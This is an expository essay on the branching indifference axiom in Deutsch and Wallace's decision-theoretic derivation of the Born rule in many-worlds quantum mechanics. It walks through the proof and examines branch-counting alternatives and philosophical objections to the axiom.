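# The branching indifference axiom in the Deutsch–Wallace derivation of the Born rule

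## What does the axiom say, and where does the proof use it?

The physicist Hugh Everett III proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in 1957. In textbook quantum mechanics, the state of a system changes smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation, until someone measures the system. Then the state jumps at random to one of the possible results. Everett dropped the jump and applied the Schrödinger equation to everything at all times, including measuring devices and observers.

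Take an electron whose spin a detector can register as up or down. Before the measurement the electron is in a superposition, α|up⟩ + β|down⟩, where the numbers α and β are the amplitudes of the two results. After the measurement the equation gives

α|up⟩|observer sees up⟩ + β|down⟩|observer sees down⟩.

Both terms remain. Traces of the result spread through the apparatus, the air and the light in the room, and this process, called decoherence, stops the two terms from interfering with each other. Each is then a roughly classical history, called a branch or world, with its own copy of the observer. A branch's weight is the squared magnitude of its amplitude (here |α|² or |β|²), and the weights of all branches sum to one.

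In textbook quantum mechanics, the Born rule equates the probability of a result with its weight, and experiments confirm the rule. Everett's theory keeps the weights but has no obvious place for the probabilities, since an observer who knows the state knows that both results will happen. It is then unclear what it could mean to give "up" a probability of 0.9, and why the number should be 0.9 when there seem to be two branches and one of them is up. Everett partly answered the second question. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi 2017) recounts his proof that any measure on branches that is unchanged by further branching must equal their weight. The proof leaves open why a measure of how much branches matter should be unchanged by further branching. Branching indifference is a closely related assumption about rational choice.

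In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999), the physicist David Deutsch imagined a player who believes all of quantum theory except its probability rule, and who must put a value on games that pay according to the result of a measurement. Let V be the value of a game that pays x₁ on one result and x₂ on the other, with equal amplitudes. The banker who pays out holds a position worth −V. If the banker also receives a fixed payment of x₁ + x₂, the banker ends up with x₂ where the player gets x₁, and with x₁ where the player gets x₂. Because the amplitudes are equal, this is the player's own game with the labels swapped, so it is also worth V. Hence V = x₁ + x₂ − V, and V is (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average that equal probabilities would give. Deutsch handled unequal weights by splitting results. For example, a result of weight 2/3 becomes two results of weight 1/3 each, so the equal-amplitude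 argument applies.

### From Deutsch's games to Wallace's axioms

Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, replied in the same year that the derivation fails because it includes hidden probabilistic assumptions. David Wallace defended the derivation but agreed that it had an unstated premise, that the only details of the experiment the player cares about are which system is measured, in which state and for which quantity. Wallace (2005), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, offered a way to do without this premise. A player who cares only about the payoff will not object if someone destroys the record of which result produced it. Once the records are gone, two different games may leave the world in the same physical state, and the player then has no reason to prefer one to the other.

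Wallace closed two gaps in this argument with one principle, branching indifference. The first gap was that a realistic erasure usually splits the branch it acts on into several. The second was that the argument compared branches one to one, whereas the Born rule also requires a single branch of weight 2/3 to count for as much as two branches of weight 1/3 each.

Wallace (2009) made the principle an axiom in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. He works in a Hilbert space, which contains all the quantum states open to the agent and their surroundings. States at right angles to one another in this space are mutually exclusive. Wallace divides the space into macrostates, sets of quantum states that count as the same large-scale situation. A branch is the part of the total state that lies in one macrostate. Decoherence largely settles where the macrostates lie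 but not how finely to draw them, so the number of branches is partly the modeller's choice.

Macrostates are grouped into rewards, and the agent has no preference between macrostates in the same reward. Wallace's example is a cheque for a million dollars, where the agent doesn't care what colour the cheque is. An act is a physical process the agent can choose, such as preparing an electron, measuring it and paying out on the result. Since all of these steps are ordinary physics in Everett's theory, a single unitary transformation (one that preserves total weight and keeps mutually exclusive states exclusive) can represent the whole sequence. The agent's preferences are a ranking of the acts available in a given state.

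Wallace's axioms come in two groups. The richness axioms fix which acts are on offer:

- *Reward availability*: from any macrostate, some act gives all the agent's future selves any chosen reward.
- *Branching availability*: the agent can split a branch into pieces of any chosen proportions while keeping its reward.
- *Erasure*: for any two states within the same reward, there are acts that keep the reward and bring both to one identical final state.
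- *Problem continuity*: if an act is available, so are all acts sufficiently close to it.

To these Wallace adds some housekeeping conditions on acts. The important one is irreversibility: no act makes separate branches merge again.

The rationality axioms constrain the ranking itself:

- *Ordering*: the agent can rank any two acts, ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive.
- *Diachronic consistency*: if the future self on every branch finds one continuation at least as good as another, so does the present agent; if one of them strictly prefers it, so does the present agent.
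- *Macrostate indifference*: the agent does not care about microscopic detail within a macrostate.
- *Branching indifference*: the agent is indifferent to any act that leaves every future self with the reward already held.
- *State supervenience*: preferences between acts depend only on the physical states the acts produce.
- *Solution continuity*: very small changes to two acts do not reverse a strict preference between them.

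### Two statements of the axiom

In words, Wallace's version is that "an agent doesn't care about branching *per se*". Suppose a measurement would leave the agent's future selves in N different macrostates and change none of their rewards. The agent is then indifferent to whether anyone performs it. (Wallace's main reason is that branching goes on everywhere and has no definite count.)

Formally, let r be a reward, M a macrostate inside r, ψ a state in M, and U an act available at M.

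If Uψ lies in r, then U ~ 1 at ψ.

Here Uψ is the state the act U produces, 1 is the act of doing nothing, and ~ stands for indifference. Uψ lies in r exactly when every branch it contains carries the reward r. So an agent who holds r, and would still hold it on every branch after U, is indifferent between U and doing nothing.

The formal version doesn't mention branching or restrict how many macrostates Uψ occupies, so U may split the agent's branch into a thousand or not split it at all. As Mandolesi notes, the axiom therefore also covers erasures, and the proof uses it for both branching and erasure. An agent who minded having records destroyed or losing memories of the bet would violate "branching indifference" even if they had no view about the number of branches.

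The axiom's content also depends on what "reward" means. The second part of *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2018) separates two readings. If a reward is a prize, such as cash in an envelope, then a further measurement leaves it unchanged, and the claim that the agent should not care about the measurement is substantial. Wallace, however, defines rewards by preference, so states share a reward only if the agent is indifferent between them. On that reading the axiom is nearly true by definition, and the substantial claim moves to branching availability, Wallace's assumption that some splitting acts keep the agent inside the same reward. Someone who cares about being split will deny that any such act exists. The proof needs the same commitment on either reading, so it does no harm to follow Wallace and locate it in branching indifference.

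### Games A and B: equal weights

Wallace illustrates the proof with pairs of games. In both A and B an experimenter prepares a particle in an equal superposition of + and −, then measures it. Game A pays a reward on +, game B pays the same reward on −. The games end in these states:

A: √(1/2) |+⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/2) |−⟩|no reward⟩

B: √(1/2) |−⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/2) |+⟩|no reward⟩

These are different states, because the winner in A remembers a + and the winner in B remembers a −. By the erasure axiom, though, the future self on each branch has an act that removes the record of the result and keeps the reward. If all of them perform it, both games end in the same state:

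√(1/2) |erased⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/2) |erased⟩|no reward⟩

An erasure leaves each future self with the reward it already holds, so by branching indifference that self is indifferent between the erasure and doing nothing. Wallace remarks that macrostate indifference would be enough here if erasures never caused branching, but nothing guarantees that they don't. Since every future self is indifferent to the erasure, diachronic consistency implies that the agent now finds A as good as A followed by erasure, and B as good as B followed by erasure. The two erased games produce the same state, so by state supervenience they are equally good. Ordering makes indifference transitive, so A is as good as B.

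The argument fails, as it should, when the weights are unequal. Let + have weight 0.9. After erasure, game A leaves the reward on a branch of weight 0.9 and game B leaves it on a branch of weight 0.1. Erasure can remove every difference between the games that an agent may disregard, such as the result, the apparatus and the colour of the cheque, but it cannot remove this difference in weight, because unitary acts cannot alter the weight of a branch.

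### Games C and D: one branch against two

So far branching indifference has only served to license erasures. Its more contentious use comes when the games differ in their branching. In game C the reward goes to a single branch of weight 2/3. In game D the measurement has three results of weight 1/3 each, and the reward goes to two of them:

C: √(2/3) |+⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/3) |−⟩|no reward⟩

D: √(1/3) |+⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/3) |0⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/3) |−⟩|no reward⟩

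The proof turns C into D by way of steps to which the agent is indifferent.

1. The future self on C's reward branch can perform a second measurement that splits the branch into two equal halves, X and Y, both with the reward. *Branching availability* supplies this act. (Wallace's informal sketch credits it to erasure, but the formal proof uses branching availability.) Each half has weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
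2. That future self still has the reward on both halves, and so is indifferent between splitting and not splitting. This is *branching indifference*, applied to branching proper.
3. By *diachronic consistency* the present agent finds C exactly as good as C with the split.
4. C with the split has three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with the reward, just as D has. Only the records differ, X and Y in place of + and 0. *Erasure* removes them, and *branching indifference* and *diachronic consistency* together show that the agent does not mind.
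5. The final states are now identical. By *state supervenience* and *ordering*, C is as good as D.

The argument for unequal weights depends entirely on the second step. Without it, the agent could accept the conclusion about A and B and still prefer D to C, for instance because D has two winners out of three while C has one out of two.

### The equivalence lemma and the full theorem

The same method works for any two acts with finitely many rewards, and the result is the equivalence lemma: if two acts give each reward the same total weight, the agent must be indifferent between them. The general proof needs a way to match branches when neither act is a subdivision of the other. Suppose one act delivers a reward on branches of weight 1/2 and 1/6, and another delivers it on two branches of weight 1/3, so that both totals are 2/3. Splitting each branch of the first act in the proportions of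 the second, that is, in half, gives pieces of weight 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. Splitting each branch of the second act in the proportions of the first, three to one, gives 1/4, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/12, which are the same weights in a different order. In general, a branch of weight a in one act and a branch of weight b in the other yield a matching pair of pieces, each of weight ab/w, where w is the total weight of the reward. Erasure then makes the matched pieces identical. This works for irrational weights as well as fractions, so Wallace does not need the limiting argument that Deutsch used to extend the result from fractions to all weights.

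Given the lemma, the agent cares only about an act's rewards and their weights, so an act can be treated like a lottery, with weights in place of probabilities. The rest of the proof is mostly textbook decision theory. Wallace shows that the agent can disregard an outcome only if its weight is zero, and that if two acts lead only to a better reward R or a worse reward S, the agent must prefer the one that gives R more weight. Suppose R has utility 1 and S has utility 0. A reward T in between has utility 0.6 if the agent is indifferent between T for certain and an act that gives R weight 0.6 and S weight 0.4. Now consider an act with weight 1/2 on R, 1/4 on S and 1/4 on T. By diachronic consistency, the agent can replace the T branch with its equivalent in R and S, which brings the total weight on R to 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65. This equals the original act's average utility, with weights used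 as probabilities. The continuity axioms rule out rewards infinitely better or worse than others and extend the result to infinitely many rewards. This gives the Born rule theorem, which states that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher weighted average utility.

Mandolesi rebuilt Wallace's proof line by line and found it mostly correct, with gaps that can plausibly be repaired. Some are small errors in the axioms. Erasure, for example, needs the extra condition that the two states have equal weight, since unitary acts could not otherwise bring them to the same state. A more serious gap is in the argument that only outcomes of weight zero can be disregarded. Wallace assumes that an agent who disregards each of two outcomes also disregards the two combined. This is easy to prove in classical decision theory, where one can choose what happens under each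 outcome separately. The classical proof does not carry over, because acts on different branches are parts of one unitary transformation. Mandolesi proposes defining a negligible outcome from the start as one on which the agent has no future self.

Mandolesi also adds an axiom that the agent strictly prefers at least one act to another. An agent who is indifferent to everything satisfies all of Wallace's axioms, and any set of weights would represent that agent's preferences as well as the Born weights do. Another axiom, macrostate indifference, turns out to be unnecessary. None of these repairs changes branching indifference, which the reconstructed equivalence lemma uses in the same two places as Wallace's, once for the splittings and once for the erasures. Mandolesi regards that lemma as the main ingredient of the proof, so an opponent of the result has little to gain from attacking the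 mathematics and has to reject a premise.

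## Which ways of weighting outcomes does the axiom rule out?

The obvious rival to the Born rule is to count branches. No copy of the agent can detect the weight of its own branch, so perhaps all branches should matter equally. Wallace thinks the physicist Neill Graham may have been the first to propose this, in 1973, and says people have reinvented it countless times since. Wallace denies that branches have a definite number, but they do have one in his model, so we can check which axioms a counting rule breaks.

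His test uses two acts. In A1, the agent measures a spin with equal weights on up and down, and receives a reward on the up branch. In A2, the agent does the same, and then the future self on the up branch makes a second two-way measurement, which doesn't change the reward. Let the reward be worth 100 and its absence 0. A1 ends with two branches, one of them rewarded, and A2 ends with three, two of them rewarded.

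"Counting branches" can refer to two rules. Under the average counting rule, the one Wallace discusses, the value of an act is the mean utility of its branches. Under the total counting rule, it is the sum of their utilities.

| Rule | A1 | A2 | Up self, no second measurement | Up self, second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born rule | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Average counting | 50 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
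| Total counting | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

Both counting rules rank A2 above A1, but they break different axioms. Under the average rule, the up self has 100 before the second measurement and an average of 100 after it, so that self is indifferent, as branching indifference requires. Nothing changes for the down self. By diachronic consistency, the agent should therefore be indifferent between A1 and A2 at the start, but the agent values A2 more and would give up as much as 16.7 on every branch to get it. The earlier agent and the up self would disagree if the second measurement lowered the up self's payoff by 10. The up self would refuse the measurement, since 90 is less than 100, but the earlier agent would still want it done, because the average of 90, 90 and 0 is 60, compared with 50 under A1.

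Under the total rule, the agent and the up self agree that the second measurement is worth having. More generally, an improvement on one branch always improves the sum, so the rule satisfies diachronic consistency. It violates branching indifference, because the up self wants to split even though it would keep the same reward on every branch. The rule's ranking of acts also depends on where the zero of utility is set. If the reward were worth 0 and its absence −100, both acts would total −100 and the agent would no longer prefer A2. The other two rules rank acts in the same order wherever the zero is set.

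Branching indifference alone therefore excludes only the total rule. Excluding the average rule also requires diachronic consistency, which is why Wallace says that counting violates the two together.

### Fatness, and a defence of inconsistency

The philosopher David Albert proposed, as a deliberately silly counterexample, that an agent should multiply each branch's weight by the agent's own body mass there, because "there is more of him" on the branches where he is fatter. The products, scaled to sum to one, serve as probabilities. If both selves in A1 weigh 70 kilograms, the act is worth 50. If the up self grows to 105 kilograms, up gets 105/175 of the total and the act is worth 60. The up self gets the same reward at either size and is indifferent to the change, but the earlier agent prefers him heavier and might, as Wallace suggests, hire minders to enforce a diet on the selves with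 bad outcomes. Like the average counting rule, the fatness rule satisfies branching indifference but fails diachronic consistency.

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, reject branch counting but defend it against objections based on that failure. In their example, Alice's device measures a spin whose two outcomes have equal weight, and Alice does not yet look at the result. If the result is up, Bob's device measures a second particle. If Alice counts branches, she assigns up a probability of 1/2 before Bob's measurement and 2/3 after it, because two of the three branches are then up branches. A bookmaker can exploit this shift with two bets. The first, offered before Bob's measurement, pays Alice $15 on down and costs her $15 on up. The second, offered afterwards, pays her $10 on up and costs her $20 on down.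 Each bet looks fair when Alice accepts it, but together they lose her $5 on every branch.

Sebens and Carroll reply that ordinary duplication causes the same trouble. Suppose someone will make a perfect copy of Dr Evil, and afterwards neither man can tell which he is. Before the copying, Dr Evil accepts a bet that will pay the original $100 and cost the copy $300, since he is certain he is the original. Afterwards each man gives himself an even chance of being the original, and accepts a bet that costs the original $200 and pays the copy $200. Both end up $100 poorer. Anyone who still finds the even chance reasonable, as many philosophers do, cannot treat a guaranteed loss over time as proof that Alice is irrational. The reply is good against the betting argument, but weaker against Wallace's broader complaint that agents who branch constantly could hardly act at all if their preferences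 shifted in this way. Sebens and Carroll accept that consequence on the counter's behalf, as one of the dangers of living in such a universe.

### Why the Born weight survives

Many other rules are possible, such as weighting branches by the size of their amplitudes or by the square of their weights. A short argument excludes all of them at once. Suppose that a branch's importance is positive and depends only on its weight w, and write it f(w). If splitting a branch in the proportions p and 1 − p preserves its total importance, then

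f(w) = f(pw) + f((1 − p)w).

This equation follows from different axioms depending on how the agent uses f. If the agent sums utilities multiplied by f, the equation follows from branching indifference, since a self who keeps the same reward on both pieces of a branch must value the two pieces together as much as the original branch. If the agent takes an average weighted by f, branching indifference holds automatically and the equation follows from diachronic consistency, as comparing A1 and A2 illustrates.

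Counting branches sets f(w) = 1, so the equation would require 1 = 1 + 1. Squaring the weights fails too, because a branch of weight 1/2 has importance 1/4 but its two halves have importance 1/16 each, so splitting halves the total importance. Using the size of the amplitude, √w, fails because splitting increases the total importance.

If importance is positive, the axiom allows only f(w) = f(1) × w. If a branch of weight 1 is split into n equal pieces, each has importance f(1)/n, so m of them together have importance (m/n)f(1). This determines f for every fraction. A heavier branch can always be split into a lighter one and a remainder, so f never falls as w rises. For irrational w, f(w) must therefore lie between its values at fractions just below and just above w, which again gives f(1) × w. If the importance of all branches sums to one, f(w) is the Born weight.

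Everett's 1957 argument has the same core. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, calls its premises strong axioms that quantum theory alone cannot motivate, and singles out the premise that a branch's measure depends only on the size of its amplitude. A branch counter can accept that premise, because giving every branch the same measure satisfies it trivially, but must reject the other premise, that further branching preserves the measure.

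The argument does not exclude some rules that make importance depend on something besides weight, such as body mass. Another example is what Wallace calls the fake-state rule, on which the agent applies the Born rule to a quantum state other than the real one. Splitting preserves importance under this rule, so branching indifference does not exclude it. Wallace excludes it through state supervenience, since two acts can produce the same real state but different fake ones.

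Mandolesi raises a more basic doubt about whether a rational agent must have any measure of importance at all. In one example, an agent likes a bet with equal weights on winning $1,000 and losing $100. A second bet pays $1,000 on up and nothing on down. Diachronic consistency requires the agent to think the second bet improves if the down self goes on to play the first. But the second bet already produced a self with $1,000, and the change adds another along with one who loses $100. The extra $1,000 branch can compensate for that loss only if it adds to the size or relevance of the winning branches. Mandolesi concludes that diachronic consistency presupposes some measure of relevance, and sees nothing in Everett's theory that obliges an agent to believe in one.

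A recent theorem reaches the Born weights without any axioms about choice. Lela (2026), in *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight*, assigns weights to stable records, such as the reading on a detector. The weight of a record comes from the set of possible continuations in which that record occurs. If two more detailed records divide those continuations between them with no overlap, their weights add up to the weight of the original. Lela then makes two further assumptions. Records that can be subdivided in the same ways have the same weight, and every subdivision compatible with the size of a record's component of the quantum state is available. It follows that the weight is a function g of that size, r, with

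g(√(r₁² + r₂²)) = g(r₁) + g(r₂).

This is the earlier equation written in amplitudes, and its only non-negative solutions are multiples of r². The theorem shows that the mathematics does not depend on a theory of rationality. It does less to persuade someone who counts records, giving each a weight of 1 however finely it is subdivided, because they deny that the weights of the parts must add up to the weight of the whole. It also does not give an agent a reason to care about records in proportion to r².

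### Counting against observed frequencies

Counting also predicts the wrong statistics. Suppose an experimenter repeats a measurement 100 times, with weight 0.9 on up each time, and each result produces one branch. This gives 2¹⁰⁰ branches, one for each possible sequence of ups and downs. About 96% of these sequences contain between 40 and 60 ups. Only about one in four trillion contains between 85 and 95, but those sequences carry about 94% of the total weight.

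Real experiments of this kind give about 90 ups. Sebens and Carroll point out that if counting correctly determined what an observer should expect, the data that support textbook quantum mechanics would refute Everett's version of it. This is evidence against the combination of Everett's theory and counting. An Everettian can respond by rejecting counting, but an opponent can reject Everett's theory instead.

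Saunders (2021) explains in *The Everett Interpretation* that the combined weight of the branches with the wrong statistics shrinks exponentially as the number of trials grows, though the branches still exist. Everett proved a result of this kind. Mandolesi objects that using such a result to break the tie is circular, because a small weight makes branches negligible only if weight already works like probability. Someone who counts branches could argue just as circularly that the branches with about 90 ups are negligible because there are so few of them.

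The same disagreement resurfaced in 2026. Emily Adlam and Jacob Barandes argue that an Everettian has no reason to expect future results to follow the Born rule, since only "very rare branches" do so. Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, replies that these branches are rare only if one counts every sequence equally, and that the existence of all the sequences does not require counting them that way. When four players are dealt one ace each, every ace is certain to turn up, but a given player still has a probability of 1/4 of getting the ace of spades. Baxter then adds the Born rule to Everett's theory as a postulate about the records an observer's continuations will hold, much as theories with a single outcome postulate their probabilities. This is enough to show that equally real branches can have unequal probabilities. But Baxter does not try to derive the rule,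 so explaining why the probabilities should follow weight still requires an argument like Wallace's or Everett's.

Saunders has tried to count branches in a way that gives the right statistics. On his proposal, which Ridley describes, branches are equally probable when their amplitudes are equal. He models this on Boltzmann's statistical mechanics, which compares large-scale states by counting equal-sized cells of microscopic possibilities. If up has weight 0.9 and down 0.1, one can divide the up outcome into nine branches of weight 0.1 and leave down as one, so that nine branches in ten are up. If A1 and A2 are divided into branches of weight 1/4, each has two rewarded branches out of four. The second measurement then no longer changes the proportion of rewarded branches, so the conflict with diachronic consistency disappears.

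Saunders's count gives the Born rule because weight determines what counts as one branch. Ridley calls the proposal a step in the right direction but objects that the equal-amplitude rule follows neither from Saunders's frequency-based view of probability nor from the core postulates of quantum mechanics. An ordinary branch counter would make the same objection, because Saunders's method counts the down branch in A2 as two even though nothing has happened to it.

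### Beliefs in place of preferences

Sebens and Carroll avoid branching indifference by asking what an agent should believe after a measurement has split the world but before she knows the result. Each copy of Alice can then wonder which branch she is on, even if she knows the complete quantum state. Sebens and Carroll assume that her credence in a detector reading should depend only on the joint state of herself and the detector. They call this the epistemic separability principle. In the earlier example, Bob's measurement affects neither Alice nor her detector, so her credence in up should stay at 1/2 even though the number of up branches has doubled.

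The principle also yields unequal probabilities. Suppose that up has weight 2/3 and down 1/3, and that two extra displays show card suits. Consider two ways of wiring the displays, each of which produces three branches of weight 1/3:

| Branch | First wiring | Second wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, ♦, ♣ | up, ♥, ♣ |
| 2 | up, ♥, ♠ | up, ♥, ♣ |
| 3 | down, ♥, ♣ | down, ♦, ♠ |

If Alice considers the detector alone, its joint state with her is the same under both wirings, so down must have the same probability in both. The same reasoning applies to ♦ on one display and to ♠ on the other. Under the second wiring, down, ♦ and ♠ all pick out branch 3, so they must have the same probability. Under the first wiring they pick out three different branches, so those branches must be equally probable. Each has probability 1/3, and up, which covers two of them, has 2/3.

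Sebens and Carroll think this should appeal to people drawn to counting, because a strengthened form of the principle recommends equal credence in cases like Dr Evil's. Someone committed to counting can still resist, because the principle does not apply when a change in the environment creates more copies of the agent outside the systems under consideration, and Bob's measurement also increases the number of Alices. Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that this increase could conceivably matter, and they describe their derivation as provisional.

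Even if the number of branches doesn't affect Alice's credences, it can still affect her preferences. Suppose that before any measurement she can pay $20 for a bet that returns $50 if her result is down. With a credence of 1/2 in down, each later Alice who cares only about her own money will be glad of the bet, both before and after Bob's measurement, since its expected profit is $5. Now suppose the later Alices care about their average wealth. Before Bob's measurement, one has gained $30 and one has lost $20, an average gain of $5. Afterwards, one has gained $30 and two have lost $20, an average loss of about $3.33. Their credences have not changed, but they now regret the bet because their average counts each branch equally.

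## Why should a rational agent be indifferent to branching?

Caring about branching is not obviously foolish. Someone who enjoys life might want as many future selves as possible, and Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, conceded that this wish does not seem at all unreasonable. (He never published the paper, and warns readers not to assume that he still endorses it.) He nevertheless defends the axiom on the practical ground that nobody could act on a preference about branching. He also argues that branches have no definite number, so there is nothing for such a preference to be about.

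### Acting on a preference about branching

Wallace thinks branching comes mainly from chaotic processes, in which microscopic differences quickly grow into large ones, rather than from physicists' measurements. He says agents branch at least trillions of times per second, though he regards any figure as arbitrary.

An agent who cared about the number of branches would have to keep track of radioactive decays and other microscopic events that have no detectable effect on the agent. They could also never finish adding up the results of a decision. A gambler can usually do this once the bet is settled, but branches keep splitting after that, so this agent would have to work out how much branching would follow from each choice until the end of the universe.

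People often want things they cannot get, so it may be unclear why any of this makes the preference irrational. Wallace answers with an example that he also used in a 2007 paper. Suppose a man says that, other things being equal, he wants to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nothing he can do will bring him any closer to this goal. In practice he will choose partners by other criteria, and Wallace argues that those criteria are his real desires and the prime number is at best an impossible dream.

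Alastair Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, finds two assumptions in this defence. The first is that what people want depends entirely on what they are disposed to do. The second, which he calls branching homogeneity, is that no available act produces more branching than any other. Wilson agrees that the axiom follows if both are true. The man in the example might still be pleased to learn that his girlfriend has a prime number of atoms, but that is a preference about how things turn out, and the axiom restricts only preferences between acts.

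Wilson mainly doubts that branching is homogeneous. It can happen everywhere and still happen faster in some places than in others. If chaotic processes cause much of it, a choice that affects where and how often such processes occur should also affect how much branching there is. Nobody yet has a satisfactory way to measure the amount, but Wilson sees no reason to think that nobody ever will.

Constant background branching would not defeat a preference about the number of branches. Suppose chaotic processes split every branch into a million over an evening, whatever the agent does. A two-way measurement at the start still doubles the final number, from one million to two million. Background branching undermines the preference only if it varies from act to act in ways the agent cannot estimate.

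Even then, the agent may be more like someone who wants humanity to survive for another billion years than like the man with the prime numbers. The physicist Adrian Kent (2013), in *One world versus many*, gives humanity's survival as an example of an aim that people can rationally pursue even though nobody could do the calculations exactly. Someone with that aim can take steps that probably help, but whether someone who cares about branching can do so depends on whether homogeneity is true.

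Kent also questions the move from what agents can do to what they ought to do. He imagines people who know they live in a computer simulation. Whenever they press a red button, the simulators replace their universe with a set of successors. The inhabitants do not know how many outcomes are possible or how many successors will have each outcome, and the simulators change both every time. The simulators also write a number inconspicuously in each universe and promise that these numbers will follow a rule. For example, if the inhabitants' universe has the number 1 and outcome A has the constant 0.3, the numbers in the A successors will always add up to 0.3. There might be two A successors, with the numbers 0.1 and 0.2, or 500 with 0.0006 each.

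The inhabitants would like to value all their successors equally, but they can't, because they don't know how many there will be. They can instead bet as if A had a probability of 0.3, which amounts to valuing each universe in proportion to the number written in it. This is the only rule available if they want an outcome's importance not to depend on how many successors have it. But the numbers are just convenient bookkeeping and don't make one universe matter more than another. Kent concludes that a strategy can be the only usable one without being rationally required.

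Wallace rejects the idea that a strategy could be rational but physically impossible to follow. If one could, he says, a rational trader would always buy shares that are going to rise. This is a good reason not to call traders irrational for failing to predict prices. But these traders still prefer shares that rise, and they choose a feasible strategy because it serves that preference as well as they can manage. In Kent's multiverse, the inhabitants use the inscribed numbers only because no other rule is left to them, and doing so does not serve their wish to value their successors equally.

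For the practical defence to succeed, Wallace therefore has to show either that an agent cannot affect the amount of branching even roughly, or that there is no such amount. Showing that branching is hard to control is not enough. Wallace denies that there is a definite number of quantum branches, whereas in Kent's multiverse there is a definite number of successors, even though the inhabitants don't know it.

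### One act at two grains

Redrawing the macrostates more finely can change the number of branches in which the agent is rewarded. Suppose a machine measures a spin with equal weights on up and down. If the result is up, it drops a banknote that flutters to the floor, and the agent keeps it. If the result is down, it does nothing. A description that records only whether a note came out has one rewarded branch and one unrewarded branch. A finer description also records which of nine floor tiles the note lands on. If every tile gets some of the weight, this description has nine rewarded branches and still one unrewarded branch.

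Both descriptions refer to the same act. If the note is worth 100 and its absence 0, the average counting rule gives the act a value of 50 on the coarse description and 90 on the fine one. The total counting rule gives 100 and 900. The Born rule gives 50 on both, because the weights of the nine rewarded branches add up to 1/2.

Wallace argues that there is no finest description that would settle how many branches there are. Macrostates that are too coarse lump together obviously different situations, such as a live cat and a dead one, and decoherence fails if they are too fine. Talk of branches makes sense only between these extremes, but this range has no sharp limits and the number of branches fluctuates wildly within it. Wallace concludes that the number of an agent's successors is meaningless, not just hard to discover, and that an agent who cares about it cares about an artefact of one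 particular description.

The banknote example supports the claim that no single count of branches is correct. To derive the axiom from that claim, Wallace also needs to show that nothing else about the amount of branching is both independent of the grain and worth caring about.

Wilson accepts that there would be little left to dispute if claims about the number of branches were never true. But he thinks this would make Everett's theory hard to understand, because there would also be no true answer to how many people there are across all the branches. He suggests instead that the number of branches is vague, as baldness is. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but a man can still definitely prefer not to be bald. Similarly, one situation might definitely contain more copies of an agent than another, even if it is indefinite how many more. Anyone who values having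 copies would then have a reason to choose the situation with more of them.

Extra measurements seem to create situations of this kind. Suppose the machine rolls a quantum die after the note lands. If we include the die's result, the coarse description has six rewarded branches instead of one and the fine description has 54 instead of nine, so the number increases under both descriptions. But a still finer description would also include whatever else happened while the die was rolling, and whatever would have happened if the machine had stayed idle. Whether rolling the die produces more branches overall then depends on how much branching these other processes cause. So Wilson's reply, like his objection to the practical defence, requires that some acts really do produce more branching than others.

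The agent must also decide how much an extra split is worth. If it is indefinite whether a measurement doubles the number of copies or raises it by one per cent, it may also be indefinite whether the agent should pay $10 for it. Such an agent could not rank every pair of acts, as the ordering axiom requires. Kent replies that Wallace's own agents face the same problem. Because branches have blurred boundaries, even the total weight of a result such as "up" is defined only to within a small margin. If two acts have almost the same weighted average, there may be no fact about which is higher. This is a fair criticism of Wallace's demand for a complete ranking. But Kent grants that the margin is probably very small, whereas in the banknote example the number of rewarded branches changes by a factor of nine.

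### Could counting survive without an exact number?

An agent may be able to use the ratio of rewarded to unrewarded branches instead of their numbers. Mandolesi suggests that there could be a best range of grains, fine enough to separate visibly different situations and coarse enough to limit interference, and that the ratio could be fairly stable within it. Mandolesi does not claim to have found such a range. But the lack of a proof that branching matters does not prove that it doesn't, so it would be unreasonable for an agent to rule out the possibility in advance.

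In the banknote example, the ratio is unstable. It moves from 1:1 to 9:1 when we include the tiles, and including a detail that varied only on the down branch would move it the other way. Mandolesi's suggestion therefore needs a reason why such effects should roughly cancel in realistic cases. But Wallace wants to show that every rational agent must accept the axiom. The philosopher Foad Dizadji-Bahmani, in *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*, points out that Sebens and Carroll's approach, like Wallace's, aims to show what credences an agent must have. Dizadji-Bahmani holds that the burden of proof is on Wallace, who has not shown that branching indifference is a requirement of rationality. If so, the mere possibility of a stable ratio is a problem for Wallace, although it gives agents no reason to count branches.

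In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja goes further and defends a counting rule, on which the agent's credence in a result should equal the proportion of branches with that result when the agent observes it. In Wallace's act A2, where a second measurement follows only an up result, an agent who looks at the first result straight away should have a credence of 1/2 in up, and one who looks only after the second measurement should have a credence of 2/3. After looking, the agent updates in the usual way and can ignore later branching. Khawaja designed the rule to avoid Wallace's objection that a branch counter's credences shift over time.

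Khawaja argues that this rule makes the agent's successors as accurate as possible. Suppose that m of the n successors will see up, and that all of them have credence c in up beforehand. If we measure each one's inaccuracy by the square of the distance between credence and truth, the total is

m(1 − c)² + (n − m)c²,

which is smallest when c = m/n. However, this sum gives every successor the same importance. If we multiply each successor's inaccuracy by the weight of their branch, the best credence is the weight of up, as the Born rule says. Khawaja sees no reason to do this, since successors on branches of low weight are no less disappointed when their predictions fail. The accuracy argument therefore helps someone who already thinks that all successors matter equally, but it cannot persuade someone who thinks that weight measures how much they matter.

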